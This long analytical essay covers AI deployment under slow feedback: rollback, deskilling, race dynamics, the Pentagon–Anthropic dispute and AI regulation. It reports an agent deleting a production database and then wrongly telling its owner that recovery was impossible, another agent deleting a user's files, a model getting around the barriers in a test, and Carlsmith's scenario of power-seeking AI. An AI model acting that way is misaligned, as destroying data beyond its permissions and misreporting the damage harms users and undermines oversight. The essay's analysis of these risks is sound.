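Accounts conflict on how Lemkin's data was restored. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that he could not roll back the changes, while Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually. The best evidence is Lemkin's own posts, which LatestLY reproduces. He wrote that Replit had told him a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database, and then that this was wrong and "the rollback did work". According to Fortune, it was the agent that had told him a rollback was impossible.

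Lemkin therefore got his data back by ignoring what the agent had told him about the damage it had done. The agent may not have been lying, and Fortune mentions that it may have been unaware of the recovery options. Either way, an owner who believed it might have given up on data that was still there. A false assurance that the backups are fine would be worse, because an owner who believed it wouldn't check them until they were needed.

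Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups. These survived, but the agent may have been able to delete them and just not done so. An owner can find out beforehand whether an agent can delete backups by checking what its credentials allow, or by telling it to delete those of a test project. Replit's rollback also covers the user's own edits, database changes and the AI conversation, according to a description quoted by The Stack, so anyone who uses it loses good work along with the bad.

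Masad apologised and announced better rollback, a planning-only mode for the agent, and automatic separation of development and production databases. The separation is probably the most useful of these, because an agent can't delete live data it can't reach. A few days after Lemkin's posts, the engineer Jack Vanlightly came across another case, in which Google's Gemini CLI agent had deleted the files of a man who was trying it out.

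### Why work becomes harder to take back

Returning work to people is usually easy in the first week and gets harder every year, even if the AI system never changes. Suppose the electricity supplier that receives 10,000 billing complaints a month needed 100 trained staff to settle them, and moved all 100 to other departments when the AI system took over. If 15% of those staff leave the company each year and it trains no replacements, 44 will remain after five years. If complaints also grow by 10% a year, those 44 could settle only just over a quarter of the complaints.

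The records change too. Staff used to write a note on each complaint for the next person to read. An AI system may store something shorter, or keep the history in a form that only its own software can use, and a clerk who takes over the case then has to start again by phoning the customer. Other systems come to rely on the AI system's speed. If the supplier now promises an answer in a minute on its website, and its debt collection software acts on that answer overnight, a clerk who takes two days will break that promise and disrupt the debt collection.

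All of this prolongs the harm from a fault. If the system settles 1% of complaints wrongly and the supplier has to keep it running for six months while hiring and training people, customers receive about 600 wrong decisions. They would have avoided these if staff could have taken over at once.

Skills fade even among people who stay. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In a 2025 study in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the doctors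 found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. If the patients in the two periods were comparable, about one patient in 17 had adenomas that the doctors would previously have found but now missed.

The patients in the two periods may not have been comparable, because the researchers didn't assign them at random. A different mix of patients, the season or some other trend could explain some or all of the fall. The fall persisted when the researchers adjusted for other factors, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The review found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skill in this way, and *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* also advises caution. A comparison of two three-month periods can't show whether the skill would come back with practice.

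Even if the loss of skill is real, it may be worth accepting. In a Danish trial with 795 patients, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of patients with AI and 46.6% without. If this gain and the loss of skill both occurred in one hospital, which nobody has shown, its doctors would find more adenomas overall as long as they used AI in at least a third of examinations. However, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that some studies of everyday practice have cast doubt on the benefit. A hospital that uses the software for every patient would be affected by the loss of skill only when the software failed and it had to rely on its doctors alone.

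### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank change course

Two companies that replaced customer service staff with AI have publicly reversed that decision, at least in part. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in early 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered the quality of service. Klarna began recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person, but kept the AI assistant.

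Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest, announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff's union said calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that it still needed the jobs, and let the staff choose whether to stay.

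Commonwealth Bank's mistake led to overtime, took up managers' time and embarrassed the bank. But it was lucky to change its mind within weeks, when it could still offer the jobs back to the people who knew how to do them. It also had a union that disputed its figures, which gave it evidence that didn't come from the people who had bought the bot. Klarna took more than a year to change its mind. In both companies, the trouble showed up quickly in calls and complaints. An organisation that cut staff where feedback is slow might not learn that it needed them until most had found other work.

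### Paying for a fallback

People stay able to do a job by doing it. The electricity supplier could send a random 5% of complaints (500 a month) to staff, which is enough to keep 20 people in practice if each spends a quarter of their time on these complaints. The supplier can also use this sample as a comparison group for its gates.

Supervising the AI system is a poor substitute for doing the work. *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* describes how people who oversee a reliable machine tend to become complacent or rely on it too much. Staff who approve the system's answers all day get little practice at deciding complaints themselves. They should therefore decide their 500 complaints without seeing what the system would have done.

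If a complaint costs $20 to settle by hand and $2 by AI, the manual sample costs the supplier an extra $9,000 a month, or 5% of the $180,000 it could save by automating everything. In an emergency, the 20 people could settle only 2,000 complaints a month, even if they did nothing else, leaving another 8,000. The supplier would have to decide in advance which complaints come first, such as those from households about to lose their electricity. It could also simplify the work temporarily by paying every claim under $30 without checking it. This would waste some money, but an unnecessary refund is easier to recover from than a winter evening without heating.

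If the fallback would reduce the cost of a long breakdown by $1 million, it is worth $108,000 a year when the chance of such a breakdown is above about 11% a year. The supplier can only guess at that chance. Managers who have to cut costs see the $108,000 in every budget but would see the $1 million saving only after a long breakdown, so they tend to cut the fallback a little each year.

The supplier can also use the purchase contract to require the vendor to export all records in a form that people and other software can read, keep the previous version available for some months after each update, and let the supplier cancel without a penalty. These terms cost little to get before signing, but the vendor has less reason to agree to them once the supplier depends on the system. A second vendor's AI system is a cheaper fallback than people, and is often good enough if the first system goes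 offline. It helps less with a hidden fault, because both products may run on the same underlying model or have the same blind spots.

A plan for returning work to people may fail if it has never been tested. Suppose it depends on ten things, such as working passwords, a current list of staff, and phone lines that someone can redirect. If each has an independent 95% chance of being in order, there is only a 60% chance that all ten are. The supplier can find the broken ones by running a drill, in which it switches the AI system off and has people settle real complaints. If staff get plenty of warning, the drill mainly tests how well they prepare for it. A one-day drill also won't show what happens in the third week, when staff are tired and their usual work has piled up, so an occasional longer drill is worth the disruption.

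Until a drill has succeeded, the supplier should plan as if it had no fallback. An untested plan will sometimes work, as Lemkin's rollback did, but managers who believe they can take the work back will let the AI system handle more of it, including more dangerous parts. If they are wrong, the plan has made things worse, because they took a risk they would otherwise have declined.

Some work can't be returned to people because no affordable number of them could do it. Nobody could have made Knight Capital's 89,000 trades a minute by hand. A trading firm can manage without human replacements because it can stop trading, and a company whose AI system writes advertisements can stop producing them. But a hospital can't stop treating patients, and an army can't stop fighting halfway through a war. When people can neither take over the work nor do without it, handing it to an AI system is close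 to irreversible from the first day, even if the system is easy to switch off.

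## How competition pushes deployment ahead of feedback

An organisation that follows the three rules bears the costs immediately. It delays revenue by holding back a system that already seems to work, and it keeps paying trained staff it could let go, while a competitor that skips the rules earns revenue right away. The harm the organisation avoids might have come years later, perhaps to somebody else.

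Companies tend to lose customers when their mistakes show quickly. If a payments company keeps blocking its customers' cards, they switch to a more careful one. But suppose two companies build AI systems that give pension advice. One tests its system for three years, and the other launches straight away. Neither will have a bad record until its customers retire. The company that skipped the testing will have more customers, and for decades outsiders will see little other difference between the two.

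A long wait for results also means that the people who approved a system may leave before the results arrive. If a fifth of executives leave their jobs each year, only about 11% of those who approve a system will still be there ten years later.

### Two firms and a harm that others bear

Suppose two firms are deciding whether to enter a new market with an AI system. A firm earns 10 if it enters alone and 5 if both enter. Each entrant creates a 20% chance of a harm of 60, or 12 on average. The firm bears a quarter of that, or 3, and outsiders bear the other 9.

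| A firm's choice | If the rival stays out | If the rival enters |
|---|---|---|
| Enter | 7 | 2 |
| Stay out | 0 | 0 |

Each competitor does better by entering, whatever its rival does, so both enter. Together they gain 4, but outsiders lose 18 on average, so society is worse off by 14. If only one entered, society would still be worse off by 2.

Unlike the players in a prisoner's dilemma, the firms have no reason to agree that both will hold back, because each gets 2 when both enter and nothing when both stay out. If they colluded, they would send one firm in and share its 7. Outsiders are the ones with a reason to object, but where feedback is slow, they may not yet know they are affected.

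If each firm must pay for all the harm it causes, entering alone is worth −2 and entering together −7, so both stay out instead of entering. But this works only if the payment is due soon enough to affect the firm's decision. If the firm's investors want a return of 15% a year, a cost of 12 due in five years counts for only about 6 today.

| When the harm appears | Cost as the firm counts it | Entering alone | Entering with a rival |
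|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 12 | −2 | −7 |
| After 5 years | 6 | 4 | −1 |
| After 10 years | 3 | 7 | 2 |

If the harm takes ten years to appear, discounting leads a fully liable firm to make the same choice as one that pays for only a quarter of the harm. The firm may also have closed by then. Even without discounting, a firm would enter an empty market if its chance of closing before the harm appears were more than one in six, and would enter against a rival if that chance were more than 58%. A law could make firms set aside the money at the start, but someone would first have to estimate the cost of a harm that nobody has seen.

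### A race in which precautions cost time

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a contest between n teams to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

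Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. They all choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so the cut gains it εse/µ. The cut costs it ε/n, because the extra risk matters only if the team wins. Gain and cost are equal when

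s = µ/(en)

If µ is en or more, the teams choose complete safety. Below that point, more rivals and more enmity both reduce safety.

If every team knows every team's capability, the most capable team wins. It takes only as many precautions as it can without making it worthwhile for the runner-up to cut its own safety and overtake. Its safety level therefore equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If e is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%.

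The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2, meaning differences in capability can matter up to twice as much as precautions.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

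Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that information about teams' capabilities made the race more dangerous. A team has a reason to gamble if it knows it is weak, and to cut corners if it is leading and sees a rival close behind. This is a reason against having AI companies publish how capable their models are, although regulators and the public may need those figures.

The percentages aren't forecasts, because the model assumes that a team without precautions is certain to cause a disaster, that there is only one winner, and that nobody learns anything along the way. It also leaves out feedback latency, which is easy to add because µ compares differences in capability with the progress lost to full precautions, and both can be measured in months. Suppose two developers with e at 1 know each other's capabilities, which can differ by up to six months of progress. If full precautions take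 one month, µ is 6 and the chance of disaster is 16%. If they take three years because outcomes take that long to appear, µ is one sixth and the chance is 94%. Waiting for slow results takes much longer than a typical lead, so the developers mostly don't wait.

### Why people deploy systems they doubt

Everyone in these two models knows how large the risk is. Carlsmith asks why people who have to guess at it would ever deploy an AI system that will go on to seek power in unintended ways.

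Carlsmith begins with reasons to expect that people wouldn't deploy unsafe AI systems. Nobody could make money from a cleaning robot that sometimes kills the cat. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft cost the company about $20 billion directly, and more in cancelled orders. Obvious faults therefore tend to keep a product off the market. He is more worried about systems that do very well in testing, because people will find those the hardest to turn down.

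The attractions of deploying an AI system include profit, prestige, curing diseases and keeping up with a competitor. Some of these remain even if the people in charge suspect a fault, because they may expect to earn money for years before anything goes wrong, or to contain the problem when it does.

Carlsmith compares this to breeding chimpanzees that are much cleverer than people. Scientists keep the chimps in a laboratory and give them food and entertainment in exchange for designing vaccines. Then a pandemic breaks out, or a politician realises that the chimps could win her an election. Anyone who refuses their help falls behind those who accept it, and each new use gives the chimps more influence outside the laboratory. People see the vaccine within weeks, but the danger builds up gradually over many decisions, none of which looks decisive.

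A developer may also release a system in violation of its own safety standards because it expects a competitor to release something worse. That can be sound reasoning for one careful developer. But most developers probably consider themselves the careful one, and if they all reason this way, they all release early.

The number of developers also matters because the least cautious one can release a system without the others' agreement. If twenty companies each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a system safe, there is an 88% chance that at least one will release it. That company would soon learn it was wrong if feedback were fast, but if feedback were slow, it could point to years without an accident while the others came under pressure to follow.

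Carlsmith doesn't think these pressures are irresistible. He writes that their strength is an empirical question, and that game theory is a poor substitute for the mess of real politics. In 2026 they were easiest to see in defence.

### Speed as policy at the Pentagon

On 9 January 2026, US defence chief Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for his department, which the government now calls the Department of War (2026). He described military AI as a race and told his staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but did not estimate either risk.

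Hegseth wanted the newest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. He listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and created a monthly board that could waive any requirement not set by statute. One of his seven priority projects was developing AI agents to manage battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". He said in a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that the department now treated such barriers as operational risks.

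He did ask for fast feedback. Units were to try AI systems in the field, report back "within days not years" and get quick updates. This is good advice for ordering spare parts, and it is close to the staging rule. It doesn't work for targeting, where the results of a strike can take longer to establish than the 30 days allowed for fielding a new model.

Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* accuses the department of measuring success by how fast it adopts technology instead of by reliability or performance. This is partly unfair, because Hegseth also ordered measures of AI's effect on missions and wanted funding to depend on them. But users and days to deployment are easy to count, while AI's effect on a war is very hard to measure before the war starts, so the easy figures will probably get most of the attention. The part of Hegseth's strategy closest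 to the undo rule is its requirement for modular designs, which allow another supplier's component to replace a bad one.

His case for speed deserves consideration, because delay could also lead to deaths if a hostile army gains a large advantage from AI. The American planners in Christiano's story reason the same way about China, and each step of their reasoning makes sense.

### Anthropic's two refusals

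Hegseth also ordered that, within 180 days, every contract for AI services should allow "any lawful use". Anthropic would not agree.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the defence department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions, and the company dropped most but kept those two.

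Anthropic's argument about weapons was close to the ordering rule. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude couldn't yet do this work reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. Anthropic also had little direct view of how the department used Claude and no technical way to enforce its terms. If Claude had picked the wrong targets, the company might never have found out, so the contract was its only control.

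Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said many of the department's other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The court later pointed out that it made little sense to treat Anthropic as both a threat and indispensable. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, military or not.

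Competitors were available. That night Sam Altman announced on X that OpenAI had agreed to provide models for the department's classified network. He said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* describes plans to use Grok, Elon Musk's AI model, on classified and unclassified networks. The court records in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* include a brief supporting Anthropic by employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity.

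In the two-firm game, a firm that stays out raises its rival's payoff from 2 to 7, but it also halves the expected harm, because one entrant creates half as much danger as two. But a single company that refuses military work may prevent very little, because the customer can buy the same work from someone else.

The government also made it more expensive to refuse. For a firm that counts all the harm as its own, entering alongside a rival is worth −7, so it would normally stay out and get 0. If the customer can impose a penalty of more than 7 for staying out, even this firm will enter. Anthropic says its exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, though no court has confirmed the figure. It could bear the loss because it has many civilian customers. When it listed its shares on 19 November,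 they closed 17% above the offer price. A company that depended on defence contracts might not have survived the same refusal.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the department had used two different laws against it. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it in public. She added that the department was free to choose another supplier. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the exclusion under the other law by two votes to one.

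According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority found it reasonable to fear that soldiers could die if Claude refused to cooperate in the middle of an operation. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would break its terms. The majority also decided that the law didn't require bad intent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the judges gave weight to Anthropic's ability to influence the model through training and updates, although the government had dropped its claim that the company could tamper with a model already in use.

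The fear that a model might refuse in mid-operation is serious, and a good reason to keep that model out of battle or buy another. But the exclusion goes further, because it can also affect other contractors' use of Claude on the department's work. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials asked the court to reconsider. They argued that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". A supplier that wants to keep its system out of a slow-feedback domain would now have to consider the risk of being designated.

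Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk and that the department wasn't using Claude for war activities (Freedom Bunker, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

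However, the department could not stop using Claude immediately. It wanted Anthropic to keep providing the model for up to six months, and it used the company's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. An organisation that adopts AI in a hurry can end up depending on a supplier it has publicly declared a danger.

### A pledge to pause, with a condition

A new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company will develop and release more capable models, took effect on the day Amodei met Hegseth. Anthropic had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

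A reasonable argument for the change is that if one careful developer pauses while the others carry on, the less careful ones end up with the most capable models, and the pause may have made nobody safer. The leader in the race model behaves similarly, taking more precautions only when its lead is larger.

But a promise to pause that depends on having a lead is weakest in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. If every developer adopted the same condition and the top two were level, neither would have to pause, whatever they had found in their own models. Outsiders would also find it hard to check a company's claim that its lead was too small. Still, a company that expects to break an unconditional pledge under pressure may do better to make one it can keep. In September, Amodei called for the industry to coordinate its pace, which would make the size of any one company's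 lead matter less.

Companies sometimes stop without waiting for their rivals. In 2026, OpenAI withdrew its long-running model from its own staff after the model got around the barriers in a test. The fault had appeared during limited use, so nobody had to predict it. A company that stopped because of a harm it expected in ten years would have no comparable evidence to show its investors.

### The case that adoption is slow anyway

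The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people who worry about an AI race overlook how slowly organisations change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing an AI method, building a product with it and getting people to use the product. A better model can arrive in months, but a hospital or a court may need years to change how it works. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work.

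Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool from the medical software company Epic, meant to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed about two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. Experiences like this make hospitals cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor also regard races to cut corners on safety as an old problem that governments can deal with industry by industry.

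Carlsmith similarly concedes that drug companies compete fiercely to be first, yet this hasn't caused a race to the bottom on drug safety. He suggests that market forces, regulation and legal liability have together raised the minimum level of safety that every company must meet.

The available figures on AI use in 2026 mostly support them, though the evidence isn't comparable from one sector to the next.

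| Sector | AI use in 2026 | Who could hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Nearly half of agents' actions in Anthropic's sample | Mostly the companies using it |
| Prescriptions | Pilots in Utah | State officials |
| Driverless taxis | Waymo in 15 US cities, barred from California's freeways | State and federal regulators |
| Defence | Orders to field new models within 30 days | The department that wants them |

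Software dominates Anthropic's sample, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but a single snapshot can't show how fast medicine or law is catching up. Driverless taxis also fit their view. Cruise lost its permits and then its funding, and Waymo lost access to freeways within days of a bad week.

Defence looks like an exception. Hegseth's strategy is a set of orders, and large organisations often carry out orders late or only on paper. But the department was already using Claude for classified work, and went on to use it in a war. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly left military AI out of their analysis, so this doesn't refute them, but their reassurance doesn't cover the domain that would be automated last under the ordering rule.

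Defence seems to differ from drug regulation because the body that sets the standard is also the customer, and it believes it is in a race itself. A drug regulator gains nothing when one company beats another to market, and it can demand evidence before anyone sells the drug. Feedback can still come late under drug regulation, though, as encainide and flecainide were already on the market when CAST exposed the danger.

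General-purpose AI models can also bypass the barriers that slow adoption in a sector. A hospital may take years to approve an AI system for advising patients, but a patient can already ask a chatbot about her medication. More patients are then exposed to AI advice without a hospital's approval, and nobody collects the outcomes.

Slow adoption doesn't guarantee that people learn in time. If the use of AI in some field doubles only every three years, but its effects take ten years to appear, exposure will still grow about tenfold before anyone sees the first effects. Leaded petrol took decades to spread, but people spent very little of that time studying its effects, because the companies selling it had no reason to.

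## Rules and agreements that could hold the order

A company that waits for slow results can lose its market to one that doesn't, so the order is hard to keep unless a rule or agreement binds all the competitors. Governments have tried laws, summit statements and voluntary accords, mostly without sequencing in mind. Whether one of these would help depends on whether its requirements get stricter as feedback slows and errors become harder to reverse, who can check compliance, and whether it binds the organisations under the most pressure to hurry.

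### Europe's high-risk list

The European Union's AI Act (2024) comes closest to a legal version of the ordering rule. It leaves most AI systems alone but sets strict requirements for a list of high-risk uses, including hiring, school admissions, credit scoring, welfare benefits, policing and work in the courts. Companies that supply systems for these uses will have to test them, log their activity, and design them so a person can override a decision or stop the system.

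Before adding a use to the list, the European Commission has to consider whether its outcomes are "easily corrigible or reversible", and harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. The criteria don't include how long a harm takes to appear, so the Commission has no explicit reason to treat one that takes ten years more strictly than one that appears overnight.

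The Act also provides for something like staging. A company may test a high-risk system on real people before selling it, normally with their consent, and only if people can reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The test can last six months, plus another six if the regulator agrees. Even a year is too short for many of the listed uses. If it takes nine months to find out whether a new employee was a good choice, a year-long test can only measure results for people hired in the first three months. If it takes two years, the test will end before the company has results for anyone.

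A regulatory sandbox, in which a company develops and tests a system under a regulator's supervision, can run longer. But WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024) notes that processing personal data in a sandbox must not lead to decisions affecting the people concerned. Under that rule, a sandbox resembles the stage in which the electricity supplier's system drafts answers that no customer receives.

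The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, before the high-risk duties had taken effect. The duties for listed uses now start on 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Each country also has an extra year, until August 2027, to open a sandbox. A document from the Council of the European Union (2026) cites delays in preparing the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance, and in setting up the national bodies that would check it.

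How the rules treat systems sold in the meantime may matter more than the delay. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin will have to meet them only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company selling to private employers therefore has a reason to launch early and then avoid major improvements. If the use of AI in hiring doubles every six months, it will grow more than sixfold during the 16-month postponement.

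The Omnibus also lets countries permit real-world tests of AI in vehicles, aircraft and machinery. These tests must meet many of the older conditions, including consent and supervision, but not the one that the system's decisions can be reversed or disregarded. The omission is understandable, because some physical actions, such as a lorry turning into a cyclist, can't be reversed. Countries must still ensure a high level of protection for health and safety, but they have no equivalent duty to keep the tests reversible.

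For most of the listed uses, companies will assess their own compliance. The Commission's AI Office will have stronger powers over many systems whose supplier also built the underlying model. Its inspectors can enter offices, copy records, question staff and demand access to the AI system. This would give them a better chance of finding a hidden fault than the California regulator had when it relied on Cruise's account of a crash. However, the AI Office must impose any penalty within five years of the infringement, or of the day it ends if it is ongoing, so it could miss the deadline for a harm that takes ten years to appear.

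The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The most detailed law about which uses of AI need special care therefore doesn't cover targeting, which the ordering rule would automate last.

### Change plans for medical devices

US medical device rules include a working gate. An AI system that reads scans may improve with new data, but requiring a regulator to approve every update would slow that improvement. Congress therefore authorised "predetermined change control plans" in 2022, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finalised its guidance on using them for AI in December 2024.

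The manufacturer submits the plan when it first applies to sell the device. The plan sets out which changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they could bring, separately and together. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. It needs a new application for a significant change outside the plan.

Suppose a device marks possible tumours on lung scans. Its plan might let the manufacturer retrain it for a new type of scanner but release the new version only if it finds at least 92% of the tumours in a set of stored scans. Doctors already know which of those patients turned out to have cancer, so the manufacturer can test the new version in a day, even though the disease took years to develop. The test can't measure whether patients live longer, but its pass mark doesn't depend on how much the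 company wants to launch.

A badly written plan could still let quality decline. If it allows each version to be one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates could reduce detection from 92% to 82%. Comparing every version with the one the FDA originally authorised would prevent this.

The FDA can hold companies to its rules despite commercial pressure because they need its permission to sell their medical devices. General-purpose chatbots have mostly been outside this system.

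### Rules for the government's own AI

The US government also has rules for its own agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Under M-25-21, a memorandum the White House budget office issued in April 2025, agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply, and must stop using systems that don't meet the requirements.

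A scheme like Robodebt, run with AI by a US agency, would almost certainly count as high-impact. Appeals would bring in evidence from people who know their own incomes, but an agency can ignore appeals, as happened with Robodebt.

Compliance depends largely on the agencies. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would seriously impede critical work, though the agency must report the waiver to the budget office. The memorandum also exempts national security systems, so it would not have restrained Hegseth's push to put new models into military use within 30 days.

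### Keeping people in charge of weapons

In November 2024 Joe Biden, then US president, and Chinese President Xi Jinping endorsed the principle that humans should retain control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. A nuclear strike cannot be undone, which makes the decision to launch one an especially poor candidate for automation. But the principle has no inspections or penalties to back it. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow an AI system that launches nuclear weapons on its own, but have not formally committed to renouncing one.

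The principle also covers only the final decision, so a president could keep full control of the launch order while depending on AI for all information about the attack. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be false, partly because ground radar didn't confirm it. If an AI system had merged the satellite and radar data before he saw them, he might have had no second source to check the warning against.

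Some experts want limits on these earlier steps too. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes proposals by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. Sisson would let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems. Jiang wants explicit bans on autonomous attacks of that kind, a military hotline for AI incidents, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Without a shared definition, the two countries could make the same promise and mean different things. For example, they might disagree about whether an officer who approves 80 targets an hour, with 45 seconds for each, has meaningful control.

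President Trump and Xi may have extended the principle when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying they agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The second limit is narrower, because it would leave minor actions to machines. China's state news agency reported that Xi spoke more generally of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control.

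According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the agreement didn't appear in any written statement after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be hard in any case, because inspectors can count missiles but can't tell from the outside of a drone whether an officer or a program chose its target.

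Even treaties limiting things that inspectors can count are in trouble. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House nevertheless sees room for progress on AI, because armed forces absorb new technology slowly and an agreement reached now could stay relevant for years even if AI models change every few months. AI's commercial origins also help, because methods for testing it are partly public and governments can refer to them without revealing secrets.

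### Promises about pace

Other proposals concern how fast companies build more capable models. The letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026, and Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed in September. Amodei called for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to embedding such evaluators without waiting for other companies, and that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

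Embedded evaluators could check claims that outsiders now have to take on trust, provided the company lets them publish what they find. METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic shows that working inside the company doesn't guarantee this. The evaluators would also need someone to act on their warnings. Coordinating the pace of deployment is even harder, because competitors who agree among themselves to hold back products may break competition law.

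On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. The following week, Trump put Jay Clayton in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo (2026). The accord could help directors learn more about their own companies, but it doesn't limit how fast a company develops AI or which work it automates first. A signatory could comply fully and still sell a targeting system.

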